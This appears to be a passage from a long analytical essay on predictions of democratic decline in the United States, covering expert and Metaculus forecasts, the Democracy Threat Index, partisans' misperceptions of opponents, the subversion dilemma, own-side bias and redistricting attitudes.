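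Only the forecast about the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, had an early deadline. Elizabeth MacDonough appears to have kept that post past June 2025. If so, the squared error is 0.02 for the corrected forecast of 14% and 0.25 for the original forecast of 50%.

In February 2025, Bright Line Watch put the same questions to its experts and to forecasters on Metaculus, who compete for prizes. The experts put the chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act before 2026 at 51%, and the Metaculus forecasters put it at 20%. The act lets a president use troops inside the country. For Trump using his constitutional power to adjourn Congress, the figures were 40% and 8%. He did neither in 2025. A crude correction for pessimism brought the experts' forecasts close to the Metaculus ones on most questions. But the Metaculus forecasters were more confident than the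 experts were after the correction that the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as director of the FBI, which it did.

### The Democracy Threat Index

The U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which Metaculus and Bright Line Watch launched in December 2025, averages the probabilities that forecasters give to a set of possible threats to democracy. Bright Line Watch reports that 11 of the 37 events still in the index for 2025–2026 had happened by August 2026. They include pardons or commutations for at least ten people affiliated with the president, White House orders targeting three or more of his prominent critics, and federal investigations of at least five leading universities. A court also held part of the executive branch in contempt, and senior Justice Department officials bypassed normal procedures both to pursue the president's opponents and to protect his allies.

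Eleven out of 37 is 30%, higher than the 22% in Little's study. But four of the events had already happened when the index was launched, so they can't be used to judge anyone's foresight. Seven of the other 33 (21%) had happened by August, with more than four months left in the year. The forecasters thought none of the remaining events was more likely than not to happen by the end of the year.

The five events that forecasters considered most likely all happened, but so did two that they considered unlikely. They gave a 13% chance that a cabinet department would award a firm a benefit worth $100 million after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security awarded a contract of that size, without competition, to GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a political fund supporting Trump. Forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader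 would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty.

In both cases, the forecasters had mostly missed an event that had already happened. AI forecasting systems found the evidence, and Metaculus then counted the events. Some threats may therefore go uncounted because nobody has looked hard enough. Metaculus also made the opposite mistake when it ruled that federal troops had been deployed in three or more large metropolitan areas. It then annulled the question and relaunched it.

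The index gives every event equal weight, so a retired admiral's campaign for Congress counts as much as the Justice Department protecting the president's allies. One of the 11 events was private individuals murdering or trying to murder at least two judges or legislators. That is a serious threat to democracy, but the government didn't do it. A partisan who predicted that Trump would attack democracy can't fairly count all 11 events as confirmation.

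In the discussion of Metaculus's (2025) announcement, the commenter who called Bright Line Watch's choice of events partisan also disputed the scoring. One question asks whether Justice Department leaders bent the rules to protect a president's family. For the Biden years the answer was "no", although prosecutors had offered Hunter Biden what the commenter called a sweetheart plea deal. Metaculus agreed to reconsider calling Bright Line Watch "nonpartisan", and also pointed out that the group's experts had rated democracy in Trump's first term more highly than the general public did.

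Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, raises a separate worry that a hundred angry partisans could join the site and push the forecasts up. Using medians makes that harder, and so far few people care enough about the index to try. He finds the index's movements believable. The forecast for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and later fell to 39%, perhaps because that November's elections went smoothly and Trump's preferred candidates lost.

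### Attempts and successes

Most of these questions are about whether someone will try to do something undemocratic, and an attempt may fail. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked its experts to assume that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a prominent Democrat in 2027–2028. They gave a 79% chance that the first such case would lead to charges, but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. The administration had already prosecuted James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and a federal judge had dismissed both cases.

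The combined probability is much lower for the most extreme events. The experts gave at most a 10% chance that a president would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court) and that the suspension would take effect. They gave similarly low odds that the federal government would refuse to carry out a court order after officials told law enforcement not to enforce it. Even these figures are probably too high, because Bright Line Watch had no past forecasts of this kind to correct them with.

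A failed prosecution still harms its target, who must pay lawyers, and it may lead other critics to keep quiet. But a partisan who says a rival will jail the opposition is predicting that prosecutions will succeed, and the evidence for successful prosecutions is much weaker than the evidence for attempts.

### What happened to the ratings

From 2017 to 2024, the experts' average rating of American democracy stayed between 61 and 70 out of 100. It fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, the month after Trump returned to office, and to a low of 53 in April. By July 2026 it had recovered to 60. On the same scale, the experts have rated Canada at 88, Mexico at 60 and an imaginary "illiberal democracy", with weakened checks on its leaders, at 47.

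The experts' predictions for 2027 have moved around as well:

| Survey | Rating at the time | Expected for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about 70 | 48, if Trump won |
| November 2024 | 67 | 53 |
| February 2025 | 55 | 47 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 | 56 |

The experts were right to expect a large fall, but the rating reached their November forecast for 2027 within about three months of the inauguration. It has since risen above that level, and the forecasts of 48 and 47 now look too low, though they could still turn out to be right in 2027. The Metaculus forecasters were also too pessimistic. They expected the experts to rate democracy at 50 at the end of 2025, but the experts surveyed in late December and the first days of January gave it 60. The rating dropped back to 56 after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president on January 3.

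Ordinary Democrats exaggerated more. Before the election, they expected to rate American democracy at 32 in 2027 if Trump won. In November 2024, when he had won but not yet taken office, they expected 51. Bright Line Watch suggests that the election may have gone better than they feared, and that people are bad at predicting how they will feel. Democrats rated American democracy at 49 in February 2025, 42 around the end of 2025 and 50 in July 2026. They thought democracy had got worse, but even the lowest of these ratings was 10 points above what they had first expected for 2027.

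Democrats now rate democracy in Trump's first term higher than they did at the time, but they have lowered their rating for 2024, Biden's last full year, from 62 to 52. They now think democracy was weaker in 2024 than in 2017, 2019 or 2020. Republicans' memories matched their earlier ratings more closely. Democrats may have realized that they overreacted in 2017, or the first term may just look mild compared with the second, in which case the change is not evidence that their original fears were exaggerated.

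### Do expert ratings track real decline?

Other organizations also report a decline. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance rates American democracy at its lowest level in the 50 years it has measured, according to Schmitz's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026). Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) for July to October 2026 lists one area of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern. But several ratings that rely on experts could all be wrong in the same way if experts in general have become gloomier.

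Ratings by the V-Dem Institute and Freedom House showed a modest worldwide decline in democracy over the decade before Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. Little and Meng looked at facts that need less judgment, such as whether governing parties lose elections. They found that governing parties had lost at a roughly constant rate since about 2000, and that the winners' share of the vote had, if anything, fallen. Of 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 seriously tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer murdered.

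V-Dem typically asks between five and ten people to code each item and uses a statistical model to adjust for unusually harsh or lenient coders. The model assumes that each coder's standards stay the same over time. If years of alarming news make all the coders harsher together, the change will show up as a decline in democracy. Little and Meng thought this explained at least some of the gap between the ratings and the facts. They also allowed that leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that election results don't capture. A leader who takes over the courts and the broadcasters, for instance, might still lose the next election.

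Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues looked for signs of the bias among Bright Line Watch's experts. Political scientists who had coded for V-Dem, or were willing to, rated all 13 countries in the comparison higher on average than did those who had declined or were unwilling. Those who often posted on Twitter about American democracy rated it at 66, compared with 65 among those who didn't use Twitter. This is decent evidence that V-Dem doesn't attract unusually gloomy coders, but as the researchers acknowledge, it can't rule out that the whole profession has become gloomier.

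In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) of Freedom House disputes the idea that alarm in the American media has swayed the organization's analysts. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* partly supports Little and Meng. It estimates democracy scores from observable facts and finds no change in the world average, or at most a modest decline. Little and Meng wrote in a reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they had wanted to start a debate, not settle the question.

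Their argument is about a world average, and they agree that democracy has declined in some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela. For the United States, Little's later study of the forecasts gives a rough idea of how much pessimism might affect experts' ratings. Experts gave an average rating of 65 across the surveys, while those whose forecasts were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic gave an average of 70. A constant bias of about five points would not produce a fall of 14 points in five months, so the bias would have to have grown suddenly to explain it.

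That is possible. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the experts' rating fell by 12 points and Democrats' by 11, while Republicans' hardly moved, so the experts reacted to Trump's return much as Democrats did. But Republicans also saw some decline. For example, fewer of them said that investigations of public officials were free of political influence, although Bright Line Watch can't tell whether they had Biden's administration in mind.

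The experts have also raised their ratings when events gave them reason to. Between September 2025 and early 2026, the share of experts who said the courts effectively limit the president rose from 18% to 32%, after the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. The share who said politicians don't use the military for political ends rose from 20% to 45%, after the National Guard withdrew from several cities. People who were just venting about Trump would probably not have made such distinctions. The overall fall therefore seems to reflect a real decline, though perhaps a smaller one than 14 points. In late 2025, the United States was passing Little and Meng's main test, which is whether governing parties still lose elections. The president's party lost that November's off-year elections, and Bright Line Watch thinks this may be why the experts' rating rose the following month.

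## How well do partisans know what their opponents would do?

Many predictions of disaster rest on the belief that supporters of the out-party, the party a person opposes, want something terrible or would at least tolerate it. Researchers can check this belief by asking people how the out-party's supporters would answer a question, then asking those supporters the same question.

Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, did this with 2,200 Democrats and Republicans in two surveys, the first in March 2021, two months after the attack on the Capitol. Participants rated the importance of four principles from 0 to 100: elections without pervasive fraud, equal legal and political rights, government agencies that don't punish political opponents, and investigations of officials without political interference.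 They then guessed how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate each principle. The guesses in the table are calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

| | Average rating by the party's own supporters | The other party's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, first survey | 89 | about 57 |
| Republicans, second survey | 89 | about 51 |
| Democrats, first survey | 90 | about 48 |
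| Democrats, second survey | 91 | about 46 |

Each side guessed 32 to 44 points too low about the other party but was nearly right about its own. People who identified strongly with a party saw a much wider gap between the parties than weaker partisans did.

These ratings are a weak test of commitment to democracy, because a person who believes the other party stole the last election can sincerely give fair elections 100 out of 100 and still want the result overturned. Questions about particular actions are more informative, but partisans also misjudge how their opponents answer them.

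In March 2025, Markant, Sah and colleagues asked 483 partisans how much a typical member of the other party would support ten actions, four violent and six undemocratic, on a scale from 0 to 100 (*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, 2025). On average, they overestimated support for every action. Democrats overestimated Republicans' support for violence by 41 points and for undemocratic practices by 46. Republicans overestimated Democrats' support by 25 and 32 points.

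The real answers came from a survey of 392 people in June 2022, so opinion could have changed before anyone made the guesses, but it would have had to change a great deal. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, analysed answers from about 45,000 Americans between September 2022 and October 2023, and found that support for undemocratic acts rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a week. Support ranged from 8% for closing polling stations in the other party's areas to 19% for censoring hostile media. At most 3% supported any of four violent acts, such as throwing rocks at protesters. People's estimates of the out-party's support were in some cases four to five times too high.

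### Some guesses are better than others

Partisans judge fairly well how much their opponents dislike them. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, asked Americans before and after the 2020 election how warmly a typical member of the other party would rate the respondent's party. Before the election, the true averages were below 20 out of 100, and people's guesses were about right on average. After the election, the median guess was 7 points too cold, mostly because the real dislike had eased a little. But many partisans wrongly infer that people who dislike them would also cheat or attack them.

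People may also know how the two sides differ but exaggerate the difference. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 visitors to a research website answer a questionnaire about morality, some as themselves and some as a "typical" liberal or conservative. The participants knew that liberals care more about preventing harm and conservatives more about loyalty and authority. But on one set of questions about harm, they thought the gap between the two groups was more than twice its actual size. They exaggerated their own side's views as well as the other side's, and liberals were the least accurate.

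In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between the parties. They asked 500 partisans six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about 1.5 standard deviations, so they thought the average Republican opposed green products when the average Republican moderately favored them. Republicans misjudged Democrats by only 0.24 standard deviations.

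Part of this difference may come from the scale. The average Democrat scored 4.1, so even a Republican who thought of Democrats as fanatical environmentalists could guess at most 0.9 points too high. The average Republican scored 3.7, so Democrats could guess up to 2.7 points too low. Other studies differ on which party makes larger errors. Democrats made the larger errors in Markant and colleagues' survey, Republicans made slightly larger ones in Pasek and colleagues' surveys, and Holliday and colleagues found the two about equal.

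### The subversion dilemma

Exaggerated fear of the other side may make people less willing to follow the rules themselves. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,973 American partisans and found that the more they thought the other side was willing to break democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. The researchers call this the subversion dilemma, in which each side breaks democratic rules because it expects the other to do so first. They took the idea from the security dilemma in international relations, where fear of attack can lead a country to strike first.

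A small model shows how this can happen to two parties that both prefer democracy. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for one party:

| | The rival keeps the rules | The rival breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The party keeps the rules | 3 | 0 |
| The party breaks the rules | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability the party assigns to the rival breaking the rules. Keeping the rules is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and breaking them is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, so breaking them is better when *p* is above one half. If the true probability is 20% but the party believes it is 60%, the party will break rules it would have kept with an accurate estimate. The rival then has good reason to raise its own estimate, and may break the rules too.

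In a post for Springer Nature with the same title as the study, Braley and her co-authors compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but what they describe is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so reassurance would be useless. Reassurance can help in a stag hunt, but only if it is true. A party that keeps the rules because someone wrongly told it that its rival would do the same ends up with its worst possible outcome.

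The survey of 1,973 people can't show that fear causes anyone to support breaking the rules. The link between the two remained after the researchers controlled for how strongly people identified with their party, how extreme their policy views were, and how much they disliked the other side. But as Pasek and colleagues point out, people who already want to bend the rules may convince themselves that their opponents would do worse. The link was weak in their own surveys, where the perceived gap between the parties explained about 1% of the variation in willingness to break norms in the first survey and 5% in the second. When they combined the two, they found no reliable link among Democrats.

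### What happens when people see the real answers?

Experiments give better evidence about cause. In two of them, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, Braley and colleagues asked partisans seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy. After each question, they told some participants how members of the other party had actually answered, for instance that most would never support a particular act. A control group got no such feedback. People who saw the real answers became less afraid that the other side would undermine democracy. They also reported being less willing to undermine it themselves, less willing to vote for candidates who break democratic norms, and warmer towards the other side.

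The result held up in a much larger study, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024), which tested treatments chosen from 252 proposals on 32,059 people. Only six of the 25 reduced support for undemocratic practices. The most effective corrected people's beliefs about the other side's commitment to democracy. It lowered support by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, roughly a fifth of the control group's average of 26.5. That is a respectable effect for a treatment that takes a few minutes, but it is much smaller than the errors the treatment corrects.

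The effect is also fragile. It disappeared when people got competing information too, such as a reminder that surveys are uncertain (Druckman 2023, *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*). Outside experiments, voters get competing information, some of it true, every day from news reports and campaign advertisements.

Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, also conclude that corrections are less reliable than researchers had hoped. They followed 9,810 partisans and found that people's beliefs about the out-party's support for violence or undemocratic practices often moved by 16 to 23 points from one survey to the next. People with settled fears would presumably answer more consistently, so some of the measured error may be guesswork, which would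 push the averages up, as with the experts' forecasts of uncommon events.

Markant and colleagues also found that the people whose guesses were furthest off trusted the real data least. The researchers tried several ways of presenting the data. Showing every individual answer, including those of the few extremists, lowered people's own support for undemocratic practices by about 6 points. Showing only the average, which the researchers had expected to work best, lowered it by 3. People who have seen real extremists on the news may find it easier to believe a chart that includes some.

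There is less evidence on how long corrections last, and most of it concerns dislike of the other party, not support for breaking rules. *How to reduce partisan animosity* (Grossmann, 2023), a podcast interview with Robb Willer, who helped lead the megastudy, reports that the megastudy's effects lasted. But Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* describes a review of 25 studies and 77 treatments that found the treatments largely ineffective at producing lasting reductions in animosity. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' experiments, Democrats who talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican felt noticeably warmer towards Republicans straight afterwards, but most of that warmth was gone within a week. The effect of a single correction probably can't outlast months of campaigning, though regular contact with accurate information might do better.

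### Do politicians gain by invoking the threat?

Braley and colleagues suggest that would-be autocrats can set off the dilemma by accusing their opponents of subverting democracy. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested something close to this on 5,008 people. In the days before the 2024 election, 3,008 Americans read a mock news story about a law that let a state's Secretary of State order new elections after finding wrongdoing. The researchers varied which party had passed the law and whether that party offered no defense, appealed to its majority, or claimed that the other party was planning fraud.

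On a scale from 0 to 1, the claim about fraud raised support for the law by 0.01 and the appeal to the majority raised it by 0.004. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Readers were 0.10 more lenient when their own party had passed the law. In Poland, 2,000 people read about a plan to take control of public broadcasting, and the researchers made those who missed the main points read it again. Saying that the rival party threatened democracy raised support for the plan by 0.04 overall and by 0.08 among supporters of the party proposing it. Support was 0.20 higher when the plan came from the reader's favorite party than when it came from the party they disliked most.

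This counts against the idea that a politician can persuade voters to accept a power grab with one well-chosen excuse. It is weaker evidence against the subversion dilemma. Only 59% of the Americans could say afterwards what justification they had read, and reading one sentence in an invented article is very different from hearing a trusted leader make accusations for years. Many partisans also believed the worst of the other side beforehand, so they may have learned nothing new from the claim.

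### Voters don't govern

These errors may be weak evidence that warnings are exaggerated. Someone who fears a rival party usually fears its leaders, and surveys of ordinary supporters may be a poor guide to what the leaders will do. In January 2021, 139 of the 211 House Republicans who voted (66%) backed objections to the results of the presidential election. Holliday and colleagues later found that only 20% of Republican voters thought their politicians should put loyalty to the party above election rules and the Constitution when a candidate disputes a result.

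The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a member of Congress could back an objection for show, expecting it to fail. But a Democrat who had relied on Republican voters' answers would have badly underestimated how many House Republicans would back one. People in those members' districts were no more likely than people elsewhere to put party first, so the members weren't following unusual constituents. Similarly, Republicans in 2021 gave high ratings to a set of principles that included not using government agencies to punish opponents, but in his second term Trump told his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies.

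Voters also tolerate politicians who do things the voters say they oppose. In the megastudy's control group, average support for undemocratic practices was 26.5 out of 100, but support for candidates of one's own party who engaged in them was 52.5. So people who misjudge what their opponents want can still correctly predict what those opponents will let their leaders do.

Pasek and colleagues also asked some of their participants about members of Congress. Democrats guessed that the average Republican member would rate the four democratic principles at 46, and Republicans guessed 42 for the average Democratic member. The researchers didn't survey Congress, so nobody knows how far off these guesses were, though the Democrats' low estimate was understandable after the January vote.

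Druckman, Kang and colleagues put such questions to 534 state legislators in the summer of 2022 (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, 2023). The legislators' own support for undemocratic practices averaged 11 on a 100-point scale, compared with the public's 26. Although their job depends on understanding voters, they made the same kind of mistake as everyone else. They put the other party's voters at 48, nearly twice the true figure, and their own party's voters at 19, which was too low.

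Correcting the mistake reduced legislators' stated support for undemocratic practices. Those who had only guessed the views of the other party's voters averaged 11.3, while those who had also seen the real figures averaged 7.8. This is the best available evidence that the subversion dilemma affects people with some power. The correction did not significantly reduce their support for violence, which also had no clear link to their beliefs about the other party's voters.

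I would put limited weight on the reassuring part of that survey, the legislators' low support for undemocratic practices.

Only 7.8% of the legislators contacted took part, and those who did may care more about democracy than the rest. Politicians also give up nothing by opposing undemocratic practices in a survey. Few House Republicans would have told a pollster in 2019 that they planned to contest a lost election.

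A prediction about what a rival government will do should therefore rest mainly on its leaders' records and stated plans. The surveys are better evidence about how fear spreads. The dilemma can arise wherever two rivals would each rather follow a rule but fear being the only one to follow it. Countries in an arms race can face it, and so can AI labs deciding whether to delay a release for safety tests. A lab that wrongly expects its competitor to skip the tests may skip its own, which gives the competitor good reason to fear being the only one that tests.

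## Why is the same conduct judged worse in a rival?

A partisan can know exactly what a rival did and still judge it unfairly, calling it a scandal when she would excuse it in her own party. This is own-side bias, the tendency to judge the same evidence or conduct more favorably when it helps or comes from one's own side. Better information about the rival won't correct it, because she applies a different standard to each party.

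In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each rated the other party as much more biased than their own. The researchers then combined the results of 51 experiments, with 18,815 American participants, to test whether one side was in fact more biased.

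All 51 studies used a matched-information design, in which people evaluate material that is identical except for one detail that makes it help or hurt their side. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated invented studies of whether executions deter murder. The methods stayed the same, but in one version executions reduced the murder rate and in the other they raised it. Both sides rated the research higher when the results supported their view.

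The average correlation between how well the material suited people's politics and how favorably they rated it was *r* = 0.245, where 0 would mean no bias. This is a modest effect, equal to a gap of about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone rating the version that suits their side will give a higher rating than someone rating the version that doesn't suit theirs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

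The average bias was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the two groups differed on some topics. In an experiment about the Zika virus, conservatives scored 0.21 and liberals 0.03, while in one about abortion, liberals scored 0.34 and conservatives showed no clear bias. The overall figure may be a little high, because the nine unpublished studies averaged only 0.14.

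### Bias or reasonable distrust?

*False Equivalence* (Baron and Jost, 2019) argues that these experiments don't measure irrational bias. A reader who has found many errors in a newspaper can reasonably doubt its next story, even if she would believe a similar story in a newspaper she trusts. She can also reasonably doubt a study that contradicts something she has good reason to believe.

A made-up example shows how this could explain the death-penalty result. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that executions don't deter murder. She thinks half of all studies are sound and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest get it right 50% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, she should think a study that finds no deterrence is 60% likely to be sound. She should think a study with the same methods that finds deterrence is only 34% likely to be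 sound. She can therefore rate the same methods differently without making a mistake. Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that unbiased people who disagree can even move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) defends the meta-analysis by arguing that prior beliefs should affect what people conclude about the death penalty, but that people should judge a study's quality by standards independent of those beliefs. People who judged evidence only by whether it agreed with them could never discover that they were wrong. The meta-analysis therefore excluded experiments that measured only people's opinions after they had read the material. Ditto also reports a survey in which 401 Americans read descriptions of results where people judged evidence by whether it agreed with them, and over 90% called those results bias.

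That survey shows that the label fits ordinary usage, but it can't show what is rational. The argument about independent standards is better, though it works best for readers who can assess a study's methods themselves. If the reader in the invented example could see that a study was sound, its result should make no difference to her rating. Most people can't tell whether a study is sound, so the result gives them some information about its quality. Ditto similarly concedes that a voter who knows little about a welfare plan may reasonably rely on which party supports it.

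In some experiments, reasonable distrust is a less likely explanation. Claassen and Ensley asked people to judge a dirty campaign trick, and people thought it was more wrong when the other party had played it. The effect was 0.19, a little below the average for all 51. Once a voter knows that a candidate has played such a trick, his party's reputation has no bearing on how wrong it was, even if she has good reason to expect more dirty tricks from that party.

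Ditto also cites an experiment in which people who watched a video of a protest were more likely to see intimidation if they opposed the cause. The effect was larger, at 0.37, but a viewer who believes such protesters are often violent could reasonably read an ambiguous gesture as a threat. Ditto's remaining example, about whether an unclear mark on a ballot counts as a vote, is weak. Its effect in the meta-analysis is 0.04, with only 100 participants, so it may be zero.

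Baron and Jost say that talk of bias makes no sense without a standard of accuracy. Kahan, Peters and colleagues had such a standard in their gun control experiment, because people could work out the right answer from a table of results. The bias effect was 0.35 for conservatives and 0.07 for liberals. This fits Baron and Jost's view that liberals currently reason better about politics, but it is one experiment on one issue. Baron and Jost also suspect that researchers chose topics on which the two sides would look alike. Ditto replies that most of the researchers weren't comparing the two sides and hadn't reported separate results for them.

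A better test would compare people who hold the same belief about the specific claim but support different parties. *Analytic Thinking and Political Belief Updating* (2020) notes that experiments tend to measure political identity and neglect these specific beliefs. Ditto reports that in experiments outside politics, people whose prior beliefs had been made equal still judged unwelcome information more harshly. Some of the 0.245 is therefore probably reasonable distrust, but the dirty-trick experiment and the research outside politics make it unlikely that all of it is.

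### Love, hate and stupidity

People may judge the same conduct worse in a rival partly because they attribute it to worse motives. In 2014 the psychologists Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges reported that Democrats and Republicans each thought their own party took part in political conflict more out of love for its own side than hatred of the other, and thought the opposite about the other party. Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern. Someone who believes a rival acts from hatred will expect it to use any new power to do harm, which could easily lead to catastrophic predictions. Offering Americans money for accurate answers about the other party reduced the bias, so people can probably judge a rival's motives more accurately when they have a reason to try.

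People may also judge opponents harshly because they assume everyone knows what they know. Someone who opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq because weapons inspectors had found no banned weapons might forget that many supporters of the invasion hadn't heard this, and conclude they wanted a war for oil. Beattie and Beattie (2023), in *Political polarization*, tested this idea in five studies. They asked 449 people in Hong Kong and 201 in the United States about news stories that one side's media had covered. Partisans overestimated how many opponents had heard the stories covered by the partisans' own media.

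The evidence that this causes hostility is mixed. People who learned new facts supporting their opinion rated their opponents more negatively, but the facts may just have made them surer that they were right. In another experiment, people judged an opponent who didn't know the relevant facts no more kindly than one who did. They were kinder to the uninformed opponent only when they rated both kinds, which made the difference in knowledge obvious.

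Partisans seem to think their opponents are more foolish than wicked. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, asked 481 Americans how many liberals and conservatives fitted descriptions such as "illogical" and "have bad intentions", on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone).

| | Unintelligent | Immoral |
|---|---|---|
| The other side | 4.44 | 3.67 |
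| Their own side | 2.75 | 2.46 |

Liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern, and three more studies, including one with a representative sample, found it again. A Pew poll had found the reverse, with 55% of Republicans calling Democrats more immoral than the average American and 36% calling them less intelligent. But that comparison is difficult to make, because the average American is hard to picture when about half the country belongs to the other side.

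These results are compatible with those of Waytz and his colleagues, because people can think their opponents are mostly fools and still think that hatred drives them when the parties fight. Hartman and colleagues' participants also thought the other side was clearly less moral than their own. But whether people see a rival as foolish or malicious matters for their predictions, because explaining a danger may change the behavior of a rival who doesn't understand it but not of one who wants the harm.

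People also seem to notice bias more easily in others than in themselves. Ditto cites the psychologist Emily Pronin's work on how hard it is to detect one's own errors of judgment. In the surveys described above, people called the patterns bias when they read about them and thought the other party had more of it. This supports the idea only indirectly, because neither survey asked people to rate their own bias. If Pronin is right, an AI lab's sincere belief that it is more careful than its competitors is poor evidence that it is.

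### Breaking the rules for a good cause

The double standard does more damage when it applies to the rules of democracy, because voters are supposed to remove politicians who break them. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) had a representative sample of Americans choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures. Those candidates lost about 11.7% of their vote share. They lost only 3.5% in match-ups that resembled real elections, where the candidates' policies fit their parties. Voters punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than support for undemocratic measures.

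Only about 13% of participants would abandon their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles if that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats were both more willing to punish the other party's candidates than their own for undemocratic behavior, and to about the same degree.

Some of this tolerance doesn't require bias. In Graham and Svolik's model, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate falls with the squared distance between his policies and hers, and falls by a further amount, δ, if he is undemocratic. If two candidates stand at −1 and 1 on a left–right scale and δ is 1, voters between −0.25 and 0.25 will always choose the more democratic candidate, while everyone else will vote for the closer one even if only he breaks the rules. If the candidates move to −0.5 and 0.5, voters between −0.5 and 0.5 will put democracy first, a range twice as wide. The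 further apart the parties are, the more a voter loses by punishing her own. But δ is the same for both candidates in the basic model, so the researchers had to extend it to account for the double standard.

A real election gave a similar result. In 2017, one of the two main candidates for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives assaulted a journalist the day before the special election. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on election day. Voters in politically moderate precincts turned against the candidate, but in strongly partisan precincts the assault made no clear difference to how people voted.

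Graham and Svolik's voters appear to know that their candidate is breaking the rules and to accept it in order to win. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that many people avoid this choice by persuading themselves that their candidate isn't breaking the rules. He described fictional actions by politicians to about 3,300 Americans, varying the policy involved and whether the action was undemocratic. In his example, a politician hosts a dinner for a group that wants more immigration. The dinner breaks no rule, but a voter who opposes immigration may still call it undemocratic.

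Right-wing participants thought undemocratic acts in support of right-wing policies were at least as democratic as ordinary, lawful acts in support of left-wing ones. Left-wing participants were equally biased. In their written explanations, some people ignored the undemocratic act and discussed the policy, while others argued that whatever was good for the country was good for democracy. Krishnarajan found the same bias among more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, though it was weaker in old, well-functioning ones.

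Some participants may have recognized that their side's conduct was undemocratic but called it democratic out of loyalty. Most of Graham and Svolik's participants could tell undemocratic practices from democratic ones, so ignorance of the rules isn't the main problem. People seem to overlook the rules when a policy they care about is at stake. A voter who does this can sincerely predict that only the other party will attack democracy, because she won't count the same acts as attacks when her own party commits them. She and her opponents could then disagree about whether the prediction came true, even if they agreed about everything that happened during a presidency.

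### Fair when we draw it

American redistricting is a real case. State politicians usually redraw electoral districts once every ten years, and they can win their party extra seats by choosing where the lines go. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's map early, California Democrats responded with a new map, and other states followed. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked Americans whether their state's districts were fair and whether they were confident that their state would count votes as intended. It grouped the answers by which party, if any, had tried to redraw the state's map early.

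| | Own party tried | Neither party tried alone | Other party tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: districts are fair | 80% | 68% | 33% |
| Republicans: districts are fair | 86% | 76% | 48% |
| Democrats: confident in the vote count | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| Republicans: confident in the vote count | 85% | 73% | 48% |

Part of the gap in perceived fairness may be justified. A party that redraws a map early usually wants to take seats from its rival, so Democrats have good reason to call a map unfair if Republicans have just redrawn it. The views of people whose own party tried to redraw the map are harder to defend. An impartial observer would probably trust a map less after either party had tried to change it for its own benefit. Yet Democrats were 12 points more likely to call their districts fair where Democrats had tried than where neither party had. For Republicans, the difference was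 10 points.

That comparison isn't conclusive, because parties can usually redraw maps only in states they control, and people may already have trusted districts more where their own party was in control. Some attempts also failed, leaving the map unchanged. Bright Line Watch calls the analysis exploratory. The answers about vote counting suggest that something besides the maps is involved, since moving a district line doesn't change how officials count ballots. People may trust a state less when the other party runs it.

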